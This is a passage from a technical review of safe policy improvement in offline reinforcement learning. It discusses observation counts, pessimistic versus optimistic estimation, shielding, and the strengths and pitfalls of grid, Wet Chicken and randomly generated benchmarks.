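where m is the number of recorded transitions and d(s) is the share of its time that the behaviour policy spends in state s. Ten thousand transitions spread evenly over 25 states and four actions give 100 observations per pair. Spread over 2,500 states, they give one. The experimenter can also keep the 25 states and have the behaviour policy take some action only 1% of the time, which leaves about four observations of that action in each state.

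Adding states makes learning harder mostly because it lowers these counts. Buckman and colleagues derive a limit on the error in the estimated value of one step (its reward plus the discounted value of the next state). For rewards between 0 and 1, the limit holds at all pairs at once with probability 1 − δ:

error ≤ 1/(1 − γ) · √( ln(2|S||A|/δ) / (2N(s, a)) ),

where |S||A| is the number of pairs. At δ = 0.05, going from 100 pairs to 10,000 while keeping the counts the same raises this limit by about a quarter. Cutting the counts by a factor of 100 multiplies it by ten. So when someone enlarges an environment and keeps the dataset the same size, nearly all of the extra error comes from having fewer observations per pair. Shrinking the dataset has almost the same effect and is a cleaner manipulation, because a larger environment usually has longer routes as well.

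How many observations count as few depends on the noise. The average of N outcomes with standard deviation σ has a standard error of σ/√N, so the relevant quantity is the true gap Δ between two actions measured in standard errors, Δ√N/σ. In the first example, the gap between the known action and a bad alternative is 0.3 and σ is about 0.46, so the gap is 0.9 standard errors at two trials, 2.1 at ten and 2.9 at twenty. Halving σ helps the ordinary learner about as much as quadrupling the data.

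Without noise, a single observation shows exactly what an action does. The ordinary learner can then be wrong only about actions it has never seen, and the experiment mostly tests the programmer's rule for those actions. Buckman and colleagues point out that tighter error bounds shrink much faster when transitions are nearly deterministic, as they expect them to be in most practical problems. If they are right, very noisy test environments exaggerate the value of caution.

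A longer horizon increases the effect of errors. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is 20 at γ = 0.95 and 100 at γ = 0.99, and errors add up over the states that a policy visits. A longer route also has more states where the policy can choose wrongly. If ten states along a route each offer one bad alternative with two trials, and each choice has the values of the first example, the probability of at least one mistake is again 61%.

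Buckman and colleagues compare choosing a policy to choosing one action from an enormous set. With 25 states and four actions, there are about 10^15 deterministic policies. The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because all those policies are built from the same 100 state-action pairs and share their errors.

Data also has to be scarcer for some actions than for others. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) notes that when two actions have equal counts, a penalty based on the count doesn't affect the choice between them. It lowers both estimates by the same amount, so the cautious method picks the same action as the ordinary learner. A count threshold doesn't help either, since it allows both actions or freezes both. The experiment therefore needs a behaviour policy that takes some actions often and others rarely.

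The number of states should include only those that at least one policy under comparison would reach. Adding a thousand rooms behind a locked door would lower the average number of observations per state-action pair without changing any policy's performance. In the analysis by Buckman and colleagues, the uncertainty about a policy is the sum of the uncertainties at the state-action pairs it visits, weighted by how often and how soon it visits them. A state that the behaviour policy never entered can therefore still matter if the learned policy would go there. A state where all actions have the same result can't lead to a harmful choice, however few observations it has.

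The experiment should vary the number of observations per relevant state-action pair. A pair is relevant if the optimal policy, the behaviour policy or the ordinary learner's policy would use it. An experimenter who knows the true environment can list these pairs and report their median count and the share with, for example, fewer than five observations. It makes sense to choose dataset sizes so that the rarely taken relevant actions have about one observation each in the smallest dataset and several hundred in the largest.

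### Why covering one good policy can be enough

Buckman and colleagues explain the advantage of caution with a general result about decisions. Suppose someone wants the option x with the highest true value f(x) but has only estimates f̂(x). Let x* be the best option and x̂ the one with the highest estimate. Then

f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ min over x of { [f(x*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)] } + max over x of { f̂(x) − f(x) }.

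The minimum is small if at least one good option isn't badly underestimated, but the maximum is small only if no option is badly overestimated. Overestimates are therefore much more dangerous than underestimates, and a method can reduce its risk by accepting more underestimates to get fewer overestimates.

To apply this to policies, write u(π) for a high-probability limit on the error in the estimated value of π, and gap(π) for how far π falls short of the optimal policy. For the ordinary learner, which they call "naïve", the loss compared with the optimal policy is at most

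min over π of { gap(π) + u(π) } + max over π of u(π).

A cautious method that subtracts α times the uncertainty from each estimate has the limit

min over π of { gap(π) + (1 + α)u(π) } + (1 − α) · max over π of u(π).

At α = 1 the maximum disappears. The cautious method then has a small limit if the data cover just one good policy well, which Jiang and Xie (2025) call single-policy coverage in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*. The ordinary learner needs good data on every policy, which they call all-policy coverage.

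In the problem with 1,000 actions, the good action has 10,000 trials and a tiny u, so the limit on the fully cautious method's loss is close to zero. When the well-known action succeeds 60% of the time and the alternatives 90%, the minimum falls on the known action and the limit is about 0.3, the same amount the count threshold lost. So the theory guarantees little when the good actions are poorly sampled.

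These formulas are upper limits on the loss, and a higher limit for the ordinary learner doesn't prove that it does worse in any particular environment. Buckman and colleagues accept this but argue that real problems are usually close to the worst case, because most policies are bad and most have little data behind them. In the earlier example, this means assuming that q is small. The assumption is plausible for something like a chemical plant, where random changes to the controls are rarely improvements, but less so where the existing policy never seriously tried the alternatives.

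They also study "proximal" methods, which penalise any departure from the policy seen in the data, however many observations support the change. These methods may therefore never find the optimal policy, even when the data describe the environment completely. They liken SPIBB to these methods, but the criticism doesn't apply to SPIBB because it stops copying the behaviour policy once the counts are high enough.

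### Results on a grid and in small video games

Buckman and colleagues tested these predictions on an 8 × 8 grid with four actions, which gives 256 state-action pairs. Each pair has its own probability of producing a reward of 1 rather than 0, moves go in a random direction 20% of the time, and γ is 0.99. They compared imitation, the ordinary learner, a method that penalises uncertainty and a proximal method, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs.

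One experiment kept the dataset at 2,000 transitions, about eight per state-action pair, and gradually changed the behaviour policy from random to optimal. The ordinary learner did well on random data but poorly on data from a nearly optimal policy, which contained few or no observations of the alternative actions. Since the number of states and the size of the dataset stayed the same, this is good evidence that counts per pair matter more than the size of the problem.

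In another experiment, the behaviour policy acted randomly half the time and optimally otherwise, and the dataset grew from one transition to 200,000. If the policy visited all states equally, 2,000 transitions would contain about four observations of each non-optimal action in each state, and 200,000 would contain about 390. The ordinary learner and the uncertainty-penalising method both approached optimal performance as the data grew, but the proximal method did not. The uncertainty-penalising method did best overall across the two experiments.

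For pairs with no observations, the experimenters drew the estimated reward at random between 0 and 1. When the behaviour policy is nearly optimal, it hardly ever tries an alternative, so many of the ordinary learner's estimates are these random numbers, and its failure is partly due to the rule for unseen actions. The results in the middle of the range, where alternatives have a few real observations, are better evidence about the effect of caution.

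They then trained neural networks on four simplified Atari games from the MinAtar suite, using 500,000 transitions per dataset. They knew of no sound way to compute uncertainty for a neural network, so the only cautious method they tested was the proximal one. The pattern was similar. The ordinary learner did well with data from random play and poorly with data from a nearly optimal player, so whether 500,000 transitions were enough depended on how they were collected. The proximal method successfully copied the nearly optimal player and improved somewhat on weaker ones.

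The game Freeway was an exception, because with behaviour policies between random and nearly optimal, the ordinary learner came close to optimal play while the cautious method barely improved on imitation. The MinAtar results are averages of only three runs, so they indicate typical performance but not how often a method fails badly.

### Whether caution is better in the worst case

Xiao and colleagues reach a conclusion that seems to contradict this theory. They study a bandit problem, which is a single decision among k actions, with n_i observations of action i. Each rule they consider picks the action with the highest value of

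μ̂_i + c/√n_i,

where μ̂_i is the average observed reward. With c = 0 this is the ordinary learner. A negative c gives a cautious rule, equivalent to RaMDP's penalty in a single state, and a positive c gives an optimistic rule that prefers uncertain actions. They measure regret, the expected difference between the best action's reward and the chosen action's.

They prove that no rule can keep its worst-case regret below a certain multiple of 1/√n_min, where n_min is the smallest count. They also prove that every rule with c in a suitable range around zero comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit. By this standard, cautious, neutral and optimistic rules are about equally good.

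This is because each rule has its own worst case. The ordinary learner does badly when a few lucky trials make a bad action look good, and the cautious rule does badly when the best action has had few trials. Xiao and colleagues also prove that for any rule, there is an environment where another reasonable rule has lower regret, by a ratio that grows without limit as the data increase.

The two results are compatible because their worst cases differ. The guarantee of Buckman and colleagues is useful when the data cover a good policy. Xiao and colleagues fix the number of observations of each action and then consider every possible environment, including those in which the best action has the fewest observations. They also offer a criterion that compares a rule's regret with the difficulty of estimating the best action's value. That difficulty is low when the data contain many trials of the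 best action. The cautious rule is nearly optimal on this criterion and the ordinary learner is not. Adopting the criterion is reasonable for someone who trusts that the existing policy often takes good actions, but not for someone who suspects that it has missed the best ones.

Their simulations with 100 actions support this. The cautious rule did best when the dataset contained many trials of either the best action or the tenth best, and few of the others. The optimistic rule did best when the dataset contained very few trials of the best action, or of each of the ten best, and more of the rest.

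The number of actions also affected which rule was best. With two actions, the cautious and optimistic rules were each best in half of the cases. As Xiao and colleagues increased the number of actions, with a random half or quarter of them well sampled, the share of problems in which the cautious rule was best quickly approached 100%. They explain this by comparing the theoretical limits on regret, which show that the optimistic rule can match the cautious one only if the well-sampled actions are exactly the worst ones. With ten actions, five of them well sampled, only one of the 252 possible selections meets that condition.

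This supports using environments with many alternatives, but the argument depends on which actions are well sampled being random. A hand-built environment has no such randomness, so a single win there for a cautious method is weak evidence. A better experiment would generate many environments, vary which actions are rare and whether the rare ones are good, and report how often each method wins.

### Shielding when data are scarce

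*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports some of the clearest gains from extra caution with small datasets. A shield removes dangerous actions before the learner chooses. The paper's shield puts an interval around each estimated transition probability, wider where there are fewer observations. It then calculates, for each action, the worst-case probability of entering an unsafe state before reaching a target. If that probability is above a chosen level, the shield removes the action from both the new policy's options and the behaviour policy that SPIBB falls back on.

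The study compares SPIBB and DUIPI with and without the shield on four benchmarks. Three are small (random environments, Wet Chicken and an 8 × 8 Frozen Lake grid), and the fourth is a simplified Pacman with about 118,000 states. Each experiment has 1,000 runs, so the 1% CVaR averages only the ten worst. The shielded versions generally did better on small datasets, and the gains were larger in the worst runs than on average. In Pacman, the shielded methods' worst 1% of runs beat the unshielded methods' average at every dataset size. With enough data, the two versions tended to perform about equally well.

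Some of this advantage probably comes from information rather than caution. The shield receives a list of unsafe and target states and a map of which transitions are possible, though not their probabilities. The map is especially valuable when data are scarce. The margin around each estimated probability is

√( ln(2/δ_T) / (2N(s, a)) ),

where δ_T is the error probability allowed for one transition. The random environments have 50 states and four actions. If each action has four possible next states, there are 800 transitions, and dividing the study's total error probability of 0.1 among them gives a margin of ±0.70 at ten observations and ±0.22 at a hundred. With fewer than five observations the margin is more than 1, so the data rule out nothing. On the smallest datasets, the shield must be relying mainly on the map and the list of states.

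The shielded methods may also have benefited from the choice of risk threshold, the level of risk at which the shield removes an action. The experimenters used the same threshold for all dataset sizes and chose one that works well on small datasets. On Frozen Lake, the shielded methods avoided the holes with small datasets but didn't reach the goal.

The study doesn't include an ordinary learner, so it can't show whether SPIBB or DUIPI is better than acting on the best estimate. It shows what a shield adds to methods that are already cautious. An experimenter could separate the two questions by adding two ordinary learners, one with the same shield and one that knows which transitions are possible but has no shield. If the shielded ordinary learner did as well as shielded SPIBB, SPIBB's own caution would be adding nothing.

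## What grid environments can and cannot show

Much of the evidence on safe policy improvement comes from environments with a few dozen states, often arranged in a grid. Experimenters can measure performance on a grid very precisely, but the result may reflect a peculiarity of that grid rather than the value of caution.

### Why researchers use grids

In a small environment, the experimenter can calculate a policy's performance instead of running the policy many times and averaging the results. For a policy π, let V(s) be the expected return from state s. These values satisfy

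V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) · [ R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a) V(s′) ],

which for 25 states is a set of 25 linear equations with 25 unknowns. A computer solves it almost instantly, and the value at the starting state is ρ(π, M). The experimenter can also compute the optimal policy, so both ends of the normalised scale are exact.

Exact scores matter most when measuring the worst runs. If scores contain measurement error, the lowest 1% will include many policies that were only unlucky in their evaluation. Even if every policy were equally good, normally distributed error with standard deviation s would make the 1% CVaR about 2.7s too low. Laroche and colleagues had this problem in their helicopter task because they scored policies by running them. The behaviour policy was the same in every run, yet it had its own CVaR curve because of evaluation errors.

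Grid environments also run fast, so experimenters can repeat a test many times and measure failure rates more precisely. For a measured failure rate of 1%, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points with 1,000 repetitions and 0.03 points with 100,000. When a method fails, the experimenter can look up which square and which action caused the failure.

### The SPIBB grid experiment

The 5 × 5 grid that Laroche and colleagues introduced with SPIBB has become a standard benchmark. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and tries to reach the top right corner by moving up, down, left or right. It moves in the chosen direction 75% of the time, to each side 10% of the time, and backwards 5% of the time. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the run.

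With γ = 0.95, the optimal policy has a performance of 0.6, the discounted value of a reward of 1 received after about ten steps. The behaviour policy has a performance of 0.4, equivalent to about 18 steps. It acts partly at random and takes some actions very rarely.

Laroche and colleagues used ten dataset sizes, from 10 to 10,000 trajectories. For each size, they generated a dataset with the behaviour policy, trained every method on it and computed the performance of each policy. They repeated this 100,000 times. The table shows the results for the settings they had selected by performance in the true environment.

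| Method | Mean performance | Worst 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | Above the behaviour policy but far from optimal, and not steadily better with more data | Very poor, at times even on very large datasets |
| High-confidence policy improvement | Cautious on small datasets, slightly better than the ordinary learner on large ones | Nearly safe |
| Worst-case planning, without its acceptance check | Worse than the ordinary learner | Too low to appear on the chart |
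| RaMDP | One of the two best | Below the behaviour policy on small datasets |
| SPIBB | Close behind the two best | Slightly behind relaxed SPIBB |
| Relaxed SPIBB | One of the two best | Above the behaviour policy |

SPIBB was slightly unsafe only when the threshold was low and the dataset had 10 trajectories. With a threshold of 20, both versions became more conservative but still came close to the optimum on large datasets.

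The ordinary learner's failures on large datasets are surprising for a problem with only 100 state-action pairs. Laroche and colleagues attribute these failures to actions that the behaviour policy takes so rarely that they may appear only once or twice even in a large dataset.

For example, moving down from the square directly to the left of the goal is a mistake, but 10% of the time the agent slips sideways into the goal. If the dataset contains only one such move and the agent happened to slip, the maximum-likelihood model gives "down" a 100% chance of reaching the goal, compared with about 75% for "right". The ordinary learner then moves down every time it enters that square, and usually ends up further from the goal.

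This also suggests why more data can make the ordinary learner worse. Laroche and colleagues gave unseen actions a pessimistic value, so the learner avoids "down" until it appears in the data. If a dataset contains λ observations of the action on average, the number of observations roughly follows a Poisson distribution. The probability that there is at least one and that all of them slipped into the goal is then

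e^(−0.9λ) − e^(−λ).

This is 0.9% at λ = 0.1, 3.9% at λ = 1 and 0.4% at λ = 5. The error therefore becomes about four times as likely as the expected number of observations rises from 0.1 to 1, and more data helps only after that. The most dangerous dataset size is different for each rare action. An action that the behaviour policy takes once in 10,000 visits is most dangerous at about 10,000 visits, which for many squares means the largest datasets in the experiment.

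### Why the robust planner stayed in the centre

Worst-case planning failed for a different reason. Its policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where the dataset has the most transitions, instead of heading for the goal. Laroche and colleagues interpret this as a preference for known outcomes. The data make it fairly certain that staying in the middle earns nothing, but some moves near the goal have few observations, so the worst case there is much worse.

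The size of the error bound makes this plausible. The bound they give for the distance between estimated and true transition probabilities is

e(s, a) = √( (2/N(s, a)) · ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ) ),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. On this grid, with δ = 0.1, it is about 7.1/√N. The largest possible distance between two sets of probabilities is 2, so with 12 or fewer observations the data rule out nothing and the worst case can send the agent anywhere. Their definition of the uncertainty set also lets rewards differ from the estimates by up to e(s, a), so poorly sampled squares may carry an imaginary cost as well. With 1,000 observations, e falls to 0.22.

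A planner that avoids the goal does very badly only because the goal is the sole source of reward. The same planner would look very safe in an environment where doing nothing is harmless and a wrong move does damage.

### How far the result extends

In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison between SPIBB and the ordinary learner on this grid, on Wet Chicken and on a 376-state task called Resource Gathering. In all three, the ordinary learner's CVaR fell well below the behaviour policy's performance at several dataset sizes. Resource Gathering has particularly uneven data, because its behaviour policy is optimal except that it takes each other action with probability 0.00001. Each experiment had only 1,000 runs, but the pattern matches the original study's.

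The ordinary learner's failure on the SPIBB grid is therefore a solid result. The ranking of the safe methods is less certain, because all 100,000 runs use datasets from a single environment. Laroche and colleagues point out that, with this many runs, any difference visible on their charts is statistically significant. The runs therefore show very precisely which method does best on that grid with that behaviour policy, but not how the ranking would change on another grid.

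### Grids built to illustrate a problem

Some grid environments were designed to illustrate safety problems rather than to rank methods. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind, presents eight small ones, each for a different problem. In one, a box blocks the agent's route to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can never retrieve it, while a slightly longer route leaves the box movable. The agent's reward depends only on the number of steps it takes and whether it reaches the goal. A separate performance score, hidden from the agent, also penalises the irreversible push.

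An agent that maximises its reward will fail here by design, since the unsafe route earns more. More data would not help, because even a safe policy improvement method with perfect knowledge of the transitions evaluates policies by the same reward, so it would push the box into the corner too. The environment therefore demonstrates well that a reward can leave out something important, but it is a poor test of caution under uncertainty.

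Leike and colleagues describe such environments as minimal safety checks. An algorithm that behaves unsafely in a tiny grid is unlikely to be safe in a complicated system, but one that passes may have a rule that happens to suit the grid. They also warn that training an agent on the hidden score would not count as progress. To rank offline methods with one of these grids, researchers would have to add what such a test needs, including a behaviour policy, a dataset with rare actions and a reward that reflects the harm.

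### How a grid can mislead

The simplest problem is that a modest amount of data removes most of the uncertainty in a small grid. On the SPIBB grid, 1,000 trajectories contain at least 18,000 transitions, or about 180 per state-action pair. With that much data, the grid remains difficult only because the behaviour policy rarely takes some actions. When Laroche and colleagues collected the data with uniformly random moves instead, the ordinary learner was safe with 100 or more trajectories. An experimenter can detect this problem before testing any safe method by plotting the performance of the ordinary learner's worst runs at each dataset size. If it never falls more than ζ below the behaviour policy's performance, the grid is too easy.

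The noise in a grid also limits what an experiment can show. Many simple grids have deterministic moves, so one observation of an action is enough to learn its effect. Laroche and colleagues found in the helicopter task that removing noise improved the behaviour policy and made SPIBB less useful. Moves on the SPIBB grid are equally random in every square, which suits SPIBB and RaMDP because they judge uncertainty by counts alone. If a machine ran smoothly at low speed and erratically at high speed, ten observations at low speed would give a much more accurate estimate than ten at high speed, even though the counts would be the same. Rerunning the experiment with several noise levels, and with noise that varies from square to square, shows how much a method depends on equal noise.

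Giving every square the same slip probabilities also makes the grid artificially hard for the ordinary learner, which has to learn each square separately. A learner that knew the probabilities were the same everywhere could pool all its observations. The smallest dataset in the experiment, ten trajectories, contains at least 180 moves, which is enough to estimate the 75% success rate with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. With that estimate and a map of the grid, the pooled learner would plan almost perfectly. Much of the ordinary learner's difficulty therefore comes from ignoring a regularity that a real engineer would probably use. Experimenters can measure how much by adding a pooled learner to the comparison.

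Rewarding only the goal limits how bad a failure can be. On the SPIBB grid, the worst policy never reaches the goal and has a performance of 0. Its normalised performance is (0 − 0.4)/(0.6 − 0.4), or −2, so the most a policy can lose is twice the most it can gain. In a chemical plant, the ratio could be a thousand to one. A method that looks acceptable on the grid because it gains often and fails rarely could be a terrible choice for the plant. The experimenter should calculate the lowest possible score and, if the loss is mild, add outcomes with larger losses.

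A single goal also makes a few squares much more important than the rest. Every successful run has to enter the goal from one of the two squares next to it, so an error there affects almost every route. To measure this dependence, the experimenter can replace the estimated probabilities for one square at a time with the true ones and retrain the ordinary learner on the same datasets. If correcting two squares removes most of the learner's failures, the experiment mainly tests the decisions made at those two squares, even if the grid has many more.

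The layout can favour one method over another. Laroche and colleagues suspect that their grid favoured RaMDP, because RaMDP was much less safe in randomly generated environments at the same setting. The grid was unfavourable to worst-case planning, since the goal was in a corner and the well-sampled squares were in the middle. Moving the goal to the middle would show whether worst-case planning did poorly because of the method or the map. It makes sense to repeat the whole comparison with several start and goal positions. The experimenter should keep every setting fixed while doing this, because RaMDP worked on this grid only within a narrow range of settings, which shows how closely a setting can fit a single map.

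A hazard on a grid may not test learning. If the program gives the agent a list of dangerous squares, a one-line rule can avoid them. If the behaviour policy always walks around a hazard and actions missing from the data have pessimistic values, the ordinary learner will also avoid the hazard, even with no evidence that it is dangerous. Imitation of the data and a fixed rule that avoids marked squares are useful baselines, because the hazard isn't testing caution if either is as safe as the safe method.

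Even a hazard that the methods have to learn about may have little effect on the results. Scholl turned one state of each random environment into a trap with a reward of −1, expecting a more interesting test of safety. The results were extremely similar to those with an extra goal in the same place. He doesn't explain why, but a trap can affect the comparison only if it is rare enough in the data for the ordinary learner to misjudge it and close enough to an attractive route for the learner to enter it. A randomly placed trap often won't meet both conditions.

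A method that works with a table may not work with a neural network. On a grid, the program stores a separate estimate for every state-action pair and counts exactly how often each pair occurred. A network shares its parameters across states, so an error in one place can alter its estimates elsewhere, and exact counts are of little use when no state occurs twice. Training a network also adds randomness. Laroche and colleagues trained an ordinary network repeatedly on one helicopter dataset and got very different policies depending on the random seed, whereas a table-based learner normally returns the same policy each time.

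A useful intermediate test keeps the grid but replaces the table with a small network that receives the agent's coordinates. The experimenter can still compute exact performance, and any change in the ranking of methods must come from the network because the environment is the same.

### Randomly generated environments

Experimenters can avoid depending on a single map by generating a new environment for every run. In the generator that Laroche and colleagues used, each action leads to one of four possible next states, and the only reward is at the state that is hardest to reach from the start. No one can tune a method to the position of a particular wall or goal in such a test, and a good result means the method does well across the generator's whole range of environments.

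But that range can be narrow. Laroche and colleagues found that the optimal performance averaged 0.6 and varied surprisingly little between environments. Changing the number of states, actions and possible next states also had little effect on their results. So 100,000 random environments may all present much the same problem, with one distant goal and no severe losses. A better generator would also vary the noise, the number of rewards and the size of the possible losses. The experimenter could then report results separately for each kind of environment, because an overall average would hide the kinds in which a method fails.

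Scholl describes a quick way to see what kind of problem an environment poses. He drew a million random deterministic policies and computed the performance of each. In random environments, the scores formed a nearly symmetrical bell curve, so high scores were about as common as low ones. He tried several environments and always got very similar results.

### Wet Chicken

In Wet Chicken, the benchmark with the boat and the waterfall, the noise varies with the boat's position. The river is a 5 × 5 grid, where x is the distance downstream and y is the position across, both from 0 to 4. The reward rises as the boat gets closer to the waterfall, up to 4. If x reaches 5, the boat goes over and starts again at (0, 0). There is no final state, so each dataset is one long trajectory.

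The current pulls the boat towards the waterfall at a speed of v = 0.6y, and turbulence pushes it up or down the river by as much as b = 3.5 − v. The new position is

x′ = round(x + a_x + v + τb),

where τ is a random number between −1 and 1, and a_x is the effect of the action. The agent can drift (a_x = 0), hold (−1), paddle back (−2), or move one square left or right across the river.

At y = 0 there is no current but strong turbulence, so a drifting boat can move up to 3.5 squares in either direction. At y = 4 the current is strong and the turbulence weak, so the boat moves between 1.3 and 3.5 squares downstream. Before rounding, the standard deviation of the boat's movement at y = 0 is about three times that at y = 4. Estimating the average movement with the same precision therefore takes about ten times as many observations at y = 0.

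The risk of an action also depends on where the boat is. At x = 4, next to the waterfall, a boat that paddles back still falls 14% of the time at y = 0, 29% at y = 3 and 45% at y = 4. At x = 3 or further upstream, it can't go over in the next step if it paddles back. The highest rewards are next to the waterfall, so a learner that overestimates its safety at x = 4 will be drawn to the squares where that error is most dangerous.

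Scholl and colleagues designed the behaviour policy by hand, without using the true probabilities. The policy heads for the middle of the river, at (2, 2), and paddles back once it is there. It takes a random action 10% of the time, because otherwise the dataset would contain only one action for each state. The table gives the reference scores and the normalised scores computed from them.

| Policy | Expected return | Normalised performance |
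|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 20.7 | −0.68 |
| Behaviour policy | 29.8 | 0 |
| Optimal | 43.1 | 1 |

The optimal policy is surprisingly similar to the behaviour policy. Scholl found that it also heads for one square and paddles back there, but its square is (3, 3). Because a small change to the behaviour policy can bring a large improvement, a cautious method has a realistic chance of finding it.

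When Scholl drew a million random deterministic policies for Wet Chicken, their scores ranged from about 3 to almost 42, with most near the low end. The behaviour policy without its random actions scores about 30, which is better than the large majority of them. Wet Chicken therefore fits the assumption that most alternatives to an existing policy are bad, which favours caution. The random environments fit this assumption less well. Using both kinds of environment partly guards against the choice of benchmark deciding which method wins.

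### Results on Wet Chicken

Scholl and colleagues compared the methods over 10,000 runs, with settings tuned separately for this benchmark. RaMDP had the best mean performance. R-MIN, which gives rarely tried actions the worst possible value, did extremely badly on small datasets but much better on larger ones. The ordinary learner had one of the lowest means.

In the worst 1% of runs, RaMDP and R-MIN had trouble competing with the methods that restrict the policy, and the ordinary learner scored too low to appear on the chart.

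The best of the restricting methods on both measures was a softened version of SPIBB, which replaces the count threshold with a budget in each state:

Σ_a e(s, a) · max(0, π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)) ≤ ε.

Here e(s, a) is an error bound that shrinks as 1/√N, and ε is the size of the budget. Only making an action more likely than it was under the behaviour policy uses up the budget. Adding a given amount of probability to an action with 4 observations uses five times as much of the budget as adding it to one with 100. The method can therefore make a small change on moderate evidence, where SPIBB would make none. The method has no proof of safety. The original SPIBB does have one, but it was among the weakest of the restricting methods.

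DUIPI, which penalises an action according to the estimated variance of its value, did not follow the general pattern. Its mean performance was among the best in the random environments but among the worst on Wet Chicken, although its worst runs there were relatively good. Scholl and colleagues attribute the poor mean to the difficulty of estimating variance in a more complex environment. DUIPI should have had an advantage on Wet Chicken over methods that only count visits, because the amount of noise varies from place to place. Tests on the random environments alone would not have revealed DUIPI's weakness.

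Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The 1% CVaR is the average of only the worst 100 of 10,000 runs, and Scholl estimated its standard error at between 0.2 and 0.7 for the ordinary learner, RaMDP and R-MIN, and almost always below 0.2 for the SPIBB family. The standard error of mean performance was below 0.1 for every method. A one-point gap in the 1% CVaR between RaMDP and another method is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, while the same gap in the mean is very unlikely to be due to chance.

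Wet Chicken avoids the equal noise of the SPIBB grid but shares some of its other weaknesses. It has only 125 state-action pairs and a single map. A fall sends the boat back to the start and loses it some reward, but the boat can then carry on as before, so the benchmark has no irreversible harm. An experimenter could subtract a fixed penalty for each fall and repeat the comparison with increasing penalties, to find how large the penalty must be for the restricting methods to overtake RaMDP on the mean as well. The optimal policy would have to be recomputed for each penalty, since a higher one makes the squares near the waterfall less attractive.

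## Choosing the behaviour policy and how the data are collected

The behaviour policy sets the minimum performance required of a new policy and determines which actions appear often in the data. Changing it can reverse the result of a comparison even when the environment stays the same.

### A behaviour policy of chosen quality

In their random environments, Laroche and colleagues control the quality of the behaviour policy with a single number, η. They require

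ρ(π_b) = η · ρ(π*) + (1 − η) · ρ(π_u),

where π* is the optimal policy and π_u is the uniform policy, which takes every action with equal probability. They tested nine values of η, from 0.1 to 0.9.

Many policies have the same performance, so the generator needs a rule for building one. It starts from the optimal action values Q*(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. A softmax turns these values into probabilities:

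π(a|s) = exp(Q*(s, a)/T) / Σ_a′ exp(Q*(s, a′)/T).

A high temperature T makes the policy nearly uniform, and a low one makes it nearly optimal. The generator sets T so that performance is halfway between the target and the optimum. It then selects a random state, moves 0.1 of probability from the best action to another action chosen at random, and repeats this until performance drops to the target.

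Suppose the optimal policy has a performance of 0.6 and the uniform policy 0.2. At η = 0.9, the target is 0.56. Softening lowers performance to 0.58, and the random changes lower it by another 0.02. At η = 0.1, the target is 0.24. Softening lowers performance to 0.42, and the random changes lower it by another 0.18.

The main text of the paper gives 50 states for these environments, but its appendix gives 25. A follow-up by two of the same researchers gives 50 for both studies. The discrepancy probably matters little, since the number of states had little effect on the results.

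The table shows the results for the two extreme values of η.

| Measure | Poor behaviour policy (η = 0.1) | Nearly optimal behaviour policy (η = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean performance | Ordinary learner and RaMDP lead | Relaxed SPIBB, RaMDP and SPIBB lead, with the ordinary learner close behind |
| Worst 1% of runs | Ordinary learner and RaMDP lead | Only the SPIBB methods are close to safe |

At η = 0.1, the SPIBB methods were too conservative on small datasets but caught up on larger ones. A researcher would conclude that SPIBB's caution is unnecessary if they tested only this setting, but essential if they tested only η = 0.9.

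Even SPIBB was not perfectly safe at η = 0.9. Laroche and colleagues point out that a normalised performance of −0.5 is still good in this setting, and that their theorem allows a small loss. Raising the threshold made the relaxed version completely safe while allowing some improvement.

A score of −0.5 sounds worse than it is because the normalised scale depends on η. The uniform policy's score on this scale is

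−η / (1 − η),

which is −0.11 at η = 0.1 and −9 at η = 0.9. The same loss of return therefore counts nine times as much at η = 0.9. A score of −0.5 there is a loss of only 5% of the distance between the uniform and optimal policies. Whether a score is above or below zero doesn't depend on the scale, but an experimenter who compares the size of failures across values of η should also report the unnormalised returns.

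### Changing the data but not the floor

Reducing η lowers the floor and also makes the behaviour policy more random, so the data include more observations of every action. We can't tell from the results at η = 0.1 which of these changes helped the ordinary learner.

In an experiment on the 5 × 5 grid, Laroche and colleagues collected the data with uniformly random moves but kept the original behaviour policy, with its performance of 0.4, as the floor and as the policy that SPIBB falls back on. The ordinary learner became safe at 100 trajectories, and it no longer showed the drops in performance seen with the original data as the dataset grew. RaMDP's penalty no longer improved on the ordinary learner.

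High-confidence policy improvement had more trouble improving on the behaviour policy than before, possibly because of its importance weights. When the behaviour policy chooses uniformly among four actions, each step at which a deterministic candidate policy would choose the same action multiplies the weight by four. Ten such steps give a weight of about a million.

Both versions of SPIBB still clearly led in the worst 1% of runs, although they were not completely safe with thresholds of 10 or less and datasets of 20 trajectories or fewer. So better coverage made the ordinary learner safe, but not better than SPIBB. The ordinary learner probably led at η = 0.1 partly because SPIBB was falling back on a bad policy. The evidence for this is only suggestive because the two experiments used different environments.

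On the random data, the original version of SPIBB slightly outperformed the relaxed version, which had been ahead on the usual data. Laroche and colleagues explain that the relaxed version benefits from a behaviour policy's tendency to take better-than-average actions. If a competent policy rarely takes an action, that is some evidence that the action is bad, so removing it when its estimated value is low is usually right. When the data come from random moves, a low count is no evidence of an action's quality.

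Random trajectories are also much longer. If an agent that moves into a wall stays where it is, random moves take about 107 steps on average to reach the goal. The agent visits each of the two squares next to the goal twice per trajectory on average, so 100 trajectories give about 50 observations of each action in each square. With that much data, a single lucky slip into the goal can hardly mislead the ordinary learner. A comparison between ways of collecting data should therefore fix the number of transitions instead of the number of trajectories.

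### Hidden knowledge of the optimal policy

Because the generator starts from Q*, its policy ranks the actions correctly in every state before the random changes. SPIBB copies this policy, and the information about Q* it carries, where the ordinary learner has too little data for reliable estimates. Some of SPIBB's advantage may therefore come from how the experimenter built the policy.

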